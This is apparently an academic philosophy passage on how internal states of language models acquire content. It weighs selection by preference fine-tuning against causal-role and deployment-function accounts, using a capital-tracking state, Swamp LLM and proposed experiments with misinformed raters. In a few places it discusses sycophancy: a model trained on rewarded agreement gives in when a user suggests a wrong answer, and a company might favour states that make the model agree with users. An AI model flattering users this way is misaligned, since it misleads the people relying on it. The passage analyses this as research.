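These results fit the view that pretraining supplies most of the states that carry facts and that fine-tuning uses or adjusts them. They count against any version of the argument in which fine-tuning creates those states from nothing. But they don't show that fine-tuning selected the states *for* tracking facts. A direction may stay the same because training maintained it or because nothing disturbed it, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the second explanation quite likely.

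The statements were also simple and uncontroversial. Nearly everyone who knows of Paris believes that it is in France, for example, and people write that it is. The direction that Du and colleagues call a truthfulness direction might therefore represent what people generally accept instead of what is true. Statements that most people get wrong would be a better test.

The comparison also does not isolate preference fine-tuning. Instruct had been through instruction tuning too, and the instruction-tuned Llama in the study was a separate model that other developers had made from the same pretrained model, not an earlier stage of Instruct. The separate model's refusal direction made Instruct refuse 98% of the harmless requests, so instruction tuning alone can probably produce much of the change in refusal.

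Du and colleagues also summarise a study of toxic language by Lee and colleagues, which did look at DPO separately. DPO taught the model many small adjustments that bypass the vectors promoting toxic text, but did not remove those vectors. If training for accuracy works the same way, a model might learn to answer "Canberra" while keeping a state that favours "Sydney". The raters would then have shaped the connections that determine which state affects the answer. On Millikan's theory that could matter a great deal, because a state's content depends on how later layers use it. The bypassed state would keep whatever function pretraining had given it.

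Researchers could use the same methods to study why models agree with their users. A pretrained model probably has states that track what a writer believes, and researchers could measure how strongly such a state affects factual answers before and after preference fine-tuning. If its influence grew, training would have recruited it for tracking the user's opinion, in competition with K. Premise 3 claims that fine-tuning for accuracy selects states for the information they carry about the world. It would be good evidence for this premise if the state's influence shrank and K's grew when raters judged accuracy.

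Researchers would need a control to tell whether training kept a state such as K or merely left it alone. They could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same prompts with the same penalty, asking raters to judge accuracy for one copy and only tone for the other. If the later layers came to rely more on K only in the first copy, the accuracy judgements would be the likely cause.

### Raters who are wrong in a known way

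That control would show whether accuracy judgements matter, but not whether they select for answers that match the facts or answers that match what raters believe. To tell these apart, researchers could use raters whose mistakes they had chosen in advance. The "raters" could be a program that picks whichever answer the researchers have labelled correct.

Suppose again that there are 190 countries, and that in 40 of them the best-known city is not the capital. The model has K and a rival state W, which here is active for each country's best-known city. Each country has two questions of the form "Is this city the capital?". In the 40 countries, one question is about the capital and the other is about the best-known city. In the other 150, one question is about the capital, for which K and W are both active, and the other is about a city for which neither is active.

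Three copies of the model each get a different group of raters. The first group is always right. The second assumes that a country's best-known city is its capital, so it is wrong on both questions about each of the 40 countries where it isn't, or 80 of the 380 questions. The third is wrong on 80 questions chosen at random. If the model starts by saying "yes" with probability 0.6, and the preferred answer earns a reward of 1, the average pushes on the connections from K and W to "yes" are as follows.

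| Raters | Push on K | Push on W |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.120 | 0.069 |
| Wrong about the 40 countries | 0.069 | 0.120 |
| Wrong equally often, at random | 0.069 | 0.040 |

With misinformed raters, for example, W is active for 190 questions and "yes" wins on all of them, so its push is 190 × 0.24 / 380 = 0.120. K is also active for 190 questions, but "yes" wins on 150 and loses on 40, a net of 110, so its push is 110 × 0.24 / 380 ≈ 0.069.

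Training strengthens both states at first, whoever the raters are, so the researchers would have to continue training until the two had competed for a while. They should also keep half of the countries of each kind out of training, which leaves the averages the same. They can't keep out all of the 40 countries, because K and W get identical updates on the other countries.

After training, the researchers would ask about the countries they had held back, and switch K and W off in turn to see which controlled the answers. With misinformed raters, at least three things could happen. W might come to control the answers, so that the model named the best-known city even for the held-back countries. K might stay in control while the model memorised the wrong answers from training and still named the real capitals of the held-back countries. Or K might gradually change until it was active for best-known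 cities, which the researchers could detect by comparing copies of the model saved during training.

If W took over with the misinformed raters, and K with both of the other groups, that would be direct evidence that training can select a state that tracks the facts despite many mistakes, as long as the mistakes have no pattern that the model can learn. If W never took over, shared misconceptions would threaten the argument less than the table suggests. With either result, someone could still hold that K represents the raters' beliefs when the raters are accurate, because those beliefs would match the facts on every question in training.

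A more ambitious version would also vary the facts. Researchers could train a small model from scratch on synthetic text about invented countries, as others have done with synthetic games of Othello. They would decide which city is each country's capital, which city the writers believe it is, and which city the raters believe it is. Some texts, such as lists of embassy addresses, would depend on where the capital is but not on anyone's beliefs about it. The researchers could then move a capital, leave all the beliefs unchanged, and train the model again. If a different internal state came to control the answers, the fact would have affected selection without going through belief. If only the model's predictions about embassies changed, a defender of the argument would have to rely on the influence of facts on people's beliefs.

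## Functions that do not come from a selection history

We can learn about a state's content from its history only if content depends on the past. Most teleosemanticists assume that it does, and critics have often treated this assumption as the theory's main weakness. It leads to strange conclusions about models that have the right parameters but acquired them in the wrong way.

### Models with the wrong past

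In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would go home and talk about philosophy just as Davidson did. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on most teleosemantic theories nothing in his head is about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a computer version, Swamp LLM, whose parameters match those of a fully trained model but came about by chance. Random bits would match a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each about once in 2^128,000,000,000 attempts, but the theory still has to cover the case. Swamp LLM would answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and it would have a state that was active for the same cities as K, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account that state represents nothing.

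It fails both of their conditions. No process selected it, and it carries no information about Australia in the causal sense, because Australia had no influence on the parameters. If the parliament had stayed in Melbourne, the same accident would have produced the same answer. In Lucky Pre-Training, training on prediction alone happens to produce the same parameters that a fine-tuned model has. The training text connected this model with Australia, so it lacks only the content that the other model gets from fine-tuning.

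Many people will find these verdicts hard to accept. No experiment on the finished networks can tell either model from its twin, and if content is supposed to help explain what a model does, two models that work identically should presumably have the same content. Suppose a researcher finds K in Swamp LLM without knowing where the network came from. She says that K represents capitals and correctly predicts that the model will do badly on geography if she switches K off. Her prediction would still hold if she learned that the network came from a lightning strike.

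A defender of the historical theory can answer that content instead explains why the model's answers fit the world. In the trained model, K makes "yes" more probable because it was active for capitals when "yes" earned a reward. In Swamp LLM, the only explanation for the fit is luck. This answer is consistent and identifies a real difference between the twins. But the defender has to concede that the researcher can predict everything the model does without knowing what, on this theory, its states represent.

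The same issue arises in practice when developers average the parameters of two fine-tuned models to make a third that nobody has trained. The new parameters depend on the old ones, so a historical theory can probably let many of the merged model's states inherit functions. But a state that resembled nothing in either original model would be in the same position as the states of Swamp LLM, at least until someone trained the merged model further.

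In a 2026 conference talk, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Coelho Mollo thinks it unlikely that theories made for animals apply unchanged to AI systems, partly because it is unclear whether training is the kind of learning that gives representational functions. He finds it plausible that the theories could be adapted, but the adapted version must show that training selected states because of how the world is, not only because of how people represent it. He also considers a new theory made specifically for networks. If it still relied on information and selection, it would probably be an adapted version of the old one. Otherwise, "representation" might mean something different in a network than in a brain, and researchers would have less reason to borrow the methods of cognitive science.

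### Functions as causal roles

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. Pumping is the heart's function relative to circulation because it helps explain how the body circulates blood. Swampman's heart pumps too, so it has the same function as anyone else's. Thumping is also a function of the heart, relative to the body's capacity to give a doctor audible signs of its condition, because it helps explain that capacity.

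On this view, K has the same function in a trained model and in Swamp LLM. To explain how either of them answers questions about capitals, we will mention that K distinguishes capitals from other cities and that the later layers respond to K.

The view has trouble explaining error. Suppose again that K is active for 200 of 1,000 cities, including 180 of the 190 capitals, and that the model says "yes" exactly when K is active. It is right about 180 capitals and 790 other cities, and wrong about the remaining 30. We could credit it with a capacity to recognise capitals that fails 30 times. But it also has a capacity to say "yes" to those 200 cities and "no" to the other 800, and relative to that capacity K is never in error. The network's causal structure doesn't favour the first description over the second, so this is the disjunction problem again. We prefer the first because of our own interest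 in having the model get capitals right.

### What makers and users want

For ordinary artefacts, people's purposes are the obvious source of a standard. A kitchen timer that rings late is faulty because the cook wanted it to ring on time.

In some older AI systems, every part had such a purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968. It followed typed instructions to move blocks, cones and balls around a simulated world. Winograd wrote the rules by hand and decided what each symbol stood for, so a symbol could clearly misrepresent a block. By contrast, nobody decided what K stands for, and the model's developers may not know that K exists.

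Millikan fits purposes into her account of selection through *derived* functions. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of hiding the animal from predators by matching its skin to the background. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has met before, its skin may take on a pattern with no history. The pattern still has the function of matching that background, because it derives this function from the mechanism that produced it. Tools can derive functions from intentions in a similar way. Screwdrivers have the function of turning screws because people kept copying the ones that did. When someone uses a screwdriver to fix a shelf, it also derives the function of driving those particular screws from that person's intention. So purposes can give functions to things with no history of their own, but for Millikan these functions still depend on the selection that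 gave people's intentions their functions.

If someone asked Swamp LLM for the capital of Australia because she wanted to go there, its answer could derive the function of naming the capital from her intention. It is less clear that this function would extend to internal states such as K, because she intends to get a true answer and has no intentions about K.

Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, reports a 2024 argument by Hurshman that the components of an opaque neural network do not get functions from engineers' intentions. On this argument, engineers' intentions can give a component a function only if the engineers have certain beliefs about how it works. They have no such beliefs about an opaque network, because its internal workings emerge in training. A parallel dispute concerns the model's words. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that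 not even a remote intention to refer lies behind ChatGPT's use of a name.

### Deployment functions

Williams thinks that Hurshman asks too much of the engineers. He presented his alternative in July 2026 at the Utrecht conference of ESPP, the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In his 2025 paper on structural correspondence, he had looked to past feedback to decide what a model's task was. The new proposal looks to what people want from the model, and defines a *deployment function* in two steps:

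1. A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's doing G by doing F.

The second step does not require anyone to know about the component. Williams gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers found in 2017 that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped by forming those plates. Williams concludes that forming them was the minerals' function.

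Likewise, suppose a company offers a chatbot to answer factual questions, and K helps by carrying information about which cities are capitals. Carrying that information is then K's function, and K misrepresents when it is active for Sydney, because it fails to make its contribution. Williams regards this as an improvement on Cummins because the system is *supposed* to answer correctly, so a component that fails to help it do so is malfunctioning and not merely playing a different causal role.

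The proposal also avoids a difficulty for the argument from fine-tuning. When raters share a mistake, training rewards "Sydney", and it is hard to call that answer an error on the basis of the training history. But a traveller who asks for the capital wants the real one, whatever the raters believed. If we knew the model's task, we could use Shea's test for the most direct explanation of success to decide whether K represents the fact or the raters' belief. Deployment supplies a task, so we don't have to work out what the raters selected for.

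The purpose of the whole model does not settle what one of its states is about. Suppose the model has no state like K and relies on W, which is active for whichever city people commonly take to be the capital. In a quiz on 190 countries where people are right about 180, W leads to 180 true answers. We could say that W contributes by carrying information about capitals, and is wrong ten times, or that it contributes by carrying information about what people believe, which is usually enough for a true answer, and is never wrong. The model's purpose is the same under both descriptions. If we always chose the first because the users want facts, any state that helped with factual questions would be about the facts, even one that recorded only which words go together. So we still need evidence about the state itself, such as what it picks out when fact and belief differ.

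### Lucky contributions

The Roman concrete example only partly distinguishes Williams's account from its rivals. Builders presumably kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, so a selection theorist can also say that the minerals had the function of resisting fracture. The accounts differ over the first wall built with the recipe. Williams holds that the minerals had their function as soon as they helped the wall do what its builders wanted, while the selection theorist holds that they had no function yet and helped only by luck.

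In 1973 Larry Wright described a case that favours the selection theorist. A small nut works loose in an engine and falls under a screw, where it happens to correct a badly adjusted valve. The engine runs better, but few people would say that adjusting the valve is the nut's function. Yet people use the engine to drive, and the nut contributes to that. Williams could accept that the nut has this function, or he could restrict component functions to parts that belong to the system as its makers built it. The restriction would exclude the nut and keep K. It is hard to see how it would apply to Swamp LLM, where every part, like the nut, is there by accident.

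Whether Swamp LLM can acquire content through use depends on what carrying information requires. Williams's component is supposed to carry information about capitals. If a good match with the capitals is enough, the counterpart of K in Swamp LLM carries that information, and it acquires content when people start using the model. If the state must match the capitals *because* of how things are in Australia, the counterpart doesn't carry that information, and using the model won't change this.

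A part that never contributes is also a problem. For example, a state that responds only to questions about Australia and always leads to "Sydney" has never helped anyone get a true answer. It therefore has no deployment function in answering questions, and without a function it can't malfunction. The model has made a mistake, but we can't explain the mistake by saying that the state misrepresents Australia. Dretske's theory had the same difficulty with consistent error, and here too a general state like K does better.

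### Whose purposes

A teacher may want a model to name the capital of Australia, while someone writing a multiple-choice quiz wants the same model to give plausible wrong answers, such as "Sydney". K may help both of them, because the model has to avoid listing the right answer among the wrong ones, so a change of purpose does not always change K's content. But if a novelist wants dialogue for a character who gets every capital wrong, W may be the only one of the two that helps, and K may only interfere. K would then represent capitals in the teacher's conversation but nothing in the novelist's, even though both conversations run on the same parameters at the same time.

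Under Williams's definition, design, deployment or use is enough to give a state a function. The developers may have designed the model to be accurate, in which case K still has a function that comes from their design while the novelist writes. The company that deploys the model may mainly want subscribers to stay. A state that tracks the user's opinion and makes the model agree with it could contribute to the company's purpose, and so have a function relative to it, while undermining the user's purpose. The account can describe this conflict, but it doesn't determine which purpose takes priority when we ask whether the state is in error.

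Products that combine a model with other software add a further difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, a planning module, or the whole system. Suppose a chatbot looks up every capital in an online encyclopaedia and copies the result. K is still active for Canberra, but it no longer affects the answer. K seems to lose its function on the deployment account when the company adds the encyclopaedia, but it keeps the function on a historical account, just as a sailor's knowledge of the stars is still about the stars after the ship gets satellite navigation.

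### What researchers want to explain

Williams's main argument for deployment functions is that they are useful in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside. Researchers who attribute content to internal states want to predict failures and make models more useful. They judge a model by the tasks people now give it, and its history matters little to them. If a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong capital, learning that some state is doing exactly what training selected it to do does little to explain the error.

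This seems right about what counts as a failure but is less convincing about how to predict one. Suppose raters rewarded agreement during training, and the model is now used at an embassy's information desk. Knowing this history, we would expect the model to give in when a visitor suggests Sydney, even if no visitor has yet done so. We can judge from the deployment function that giving in would be bad, but whether it will happen depends on causal facts about the model. The training history is often our best clue to those facts before anyone has run the experiment.

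Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the states that carry the content, and help us predict the effects of interventions. Cummins's causal roles help identify those states and predict the effects of interventions, but they explain error badly. Deployment functions add a standard of error to the same causal roles, so they support the same predictions. Selection history also provides a standard of error and explains how the states came to have their roles, but it may be a standard that nobody now wants the model to meet. How designers' and users' intentions affect the functions of components is still an open research question for the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish programme that includes Williams.

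### Purposes and the grounding problem

Harnad worried that a machine's symbols have only the meaning that people give them. Deployment functions depend on people's purposes, so explaining content by these functions might seem to leave the problem unsolved.

These functions at least don't make content a matter of interpretation. Everyone who uses a model could be ignorant of K, as the Romans were of the minerals, or could believe that it represents population. If K helps by tracking capitals, anyone who believes that is mistaken. A face in a cloud, by contrast, is there only because someone sees it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that human sentences have intrinsic meaning, in the sense that it doesn't depend on an interpreter, even though it comes from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them. So a meaning isn't second-rate just because it depends on minds.

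But a 1980s program that answers geography questions from a typed-in list of countries and capitals has deployment functions too. The entry for Australia has the function of storing the name of the capital, and it is in error if it reads "Sydney". Harnad posed his problem about symbols like these. He asked whether anything in the machine would be about Australia regardless of what we wanted. If deployment functions solved that problem, the programmer would already have solved it by typing in the list. It is more plausible that they answer a different question, namely which parts of a system keep track of what, and when they fail, given what we want from the system.

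On the historical account, people's purposes matter only as causes of what training rewards. This is a reply to anyone who thinks the account is no better off than the deployment account because, as Wolfgang Stegemann objects in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary, meaning enters these systems from outside, through the people who write the text, set the training targets and interpret the output. Suppose a faulty server had sent out the same rewards without anyone intending anything, and had kept favouring true answers because of an accidental link to an accurate atlas. Training would have selected the same states for the same reasons. On the deployment account, a purpose is part of what makes the state about capitals, so without one the state would have no content. Anyone who wants content that does not depend on our present aims has a reason to prefer the historical account,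 but would also have to accept its verdict on Swamp LLM.

### With and without preference fine-tuning

The accounts give fine-tuning very different importance. The table assumes that each model has a state like K that affects its answers about capitals.

| Source of functions | Pretraining only | Pretraining and preference fine-tuning | Swamp LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection in training | K has the function of tracking whatever made it useful for prediction, which may be text or, in some cases, the facts | K can gain the function of tracking what made answers win, including the facts if raters judged accuracy well | No functions at first |
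| Causal roles | Depends on the capacity we want to explain | The same, though K's role may be larger | As in its trained twin |
| Deployment | K has the function of tracking capitals if people want true answers and K helps by tracking them | The same, though K may help more often | As in its trained twin, if a lucky match counts as information |

Suppose someone uses a pretrained model to answer quiz questions by giving it a few examples with correct answers and then asking for the capital of Australia. If K helps the model continue with "Canberra", then on the deployment account K already has a function that involves the world. Fine-tuning might make the model far more reliable by strengthening K's connection to the answer, but K would already be about capitals. Similarly, in Lucky Pre-Training, the account implies that the lucky model's states have the same content as those of its fine-tuned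 twin if people use both models for the same purposes.

Fine-tuning can still matter on this account as evidence of what the developers want. A company that pays raters to check facts probably intends its model to be accurate, and design is one source of a deployment function. But a company with the same aim could pursue it by choosing better text for pretraining.

The complaint about identical models still partly applies to the deployment account. Two copies of a network with the same parameters and training can differ in content if a school uses one to teach geography and a laboratory uses the other only to compress text. K is about capitals in the school, but in the laboratory it may be only about which words are likely to come next. Someone who rejected the historical account because identical models should not differ in content would have to reject this one too, or explain why a difference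 in present use is more acceptable than a difference in the past.
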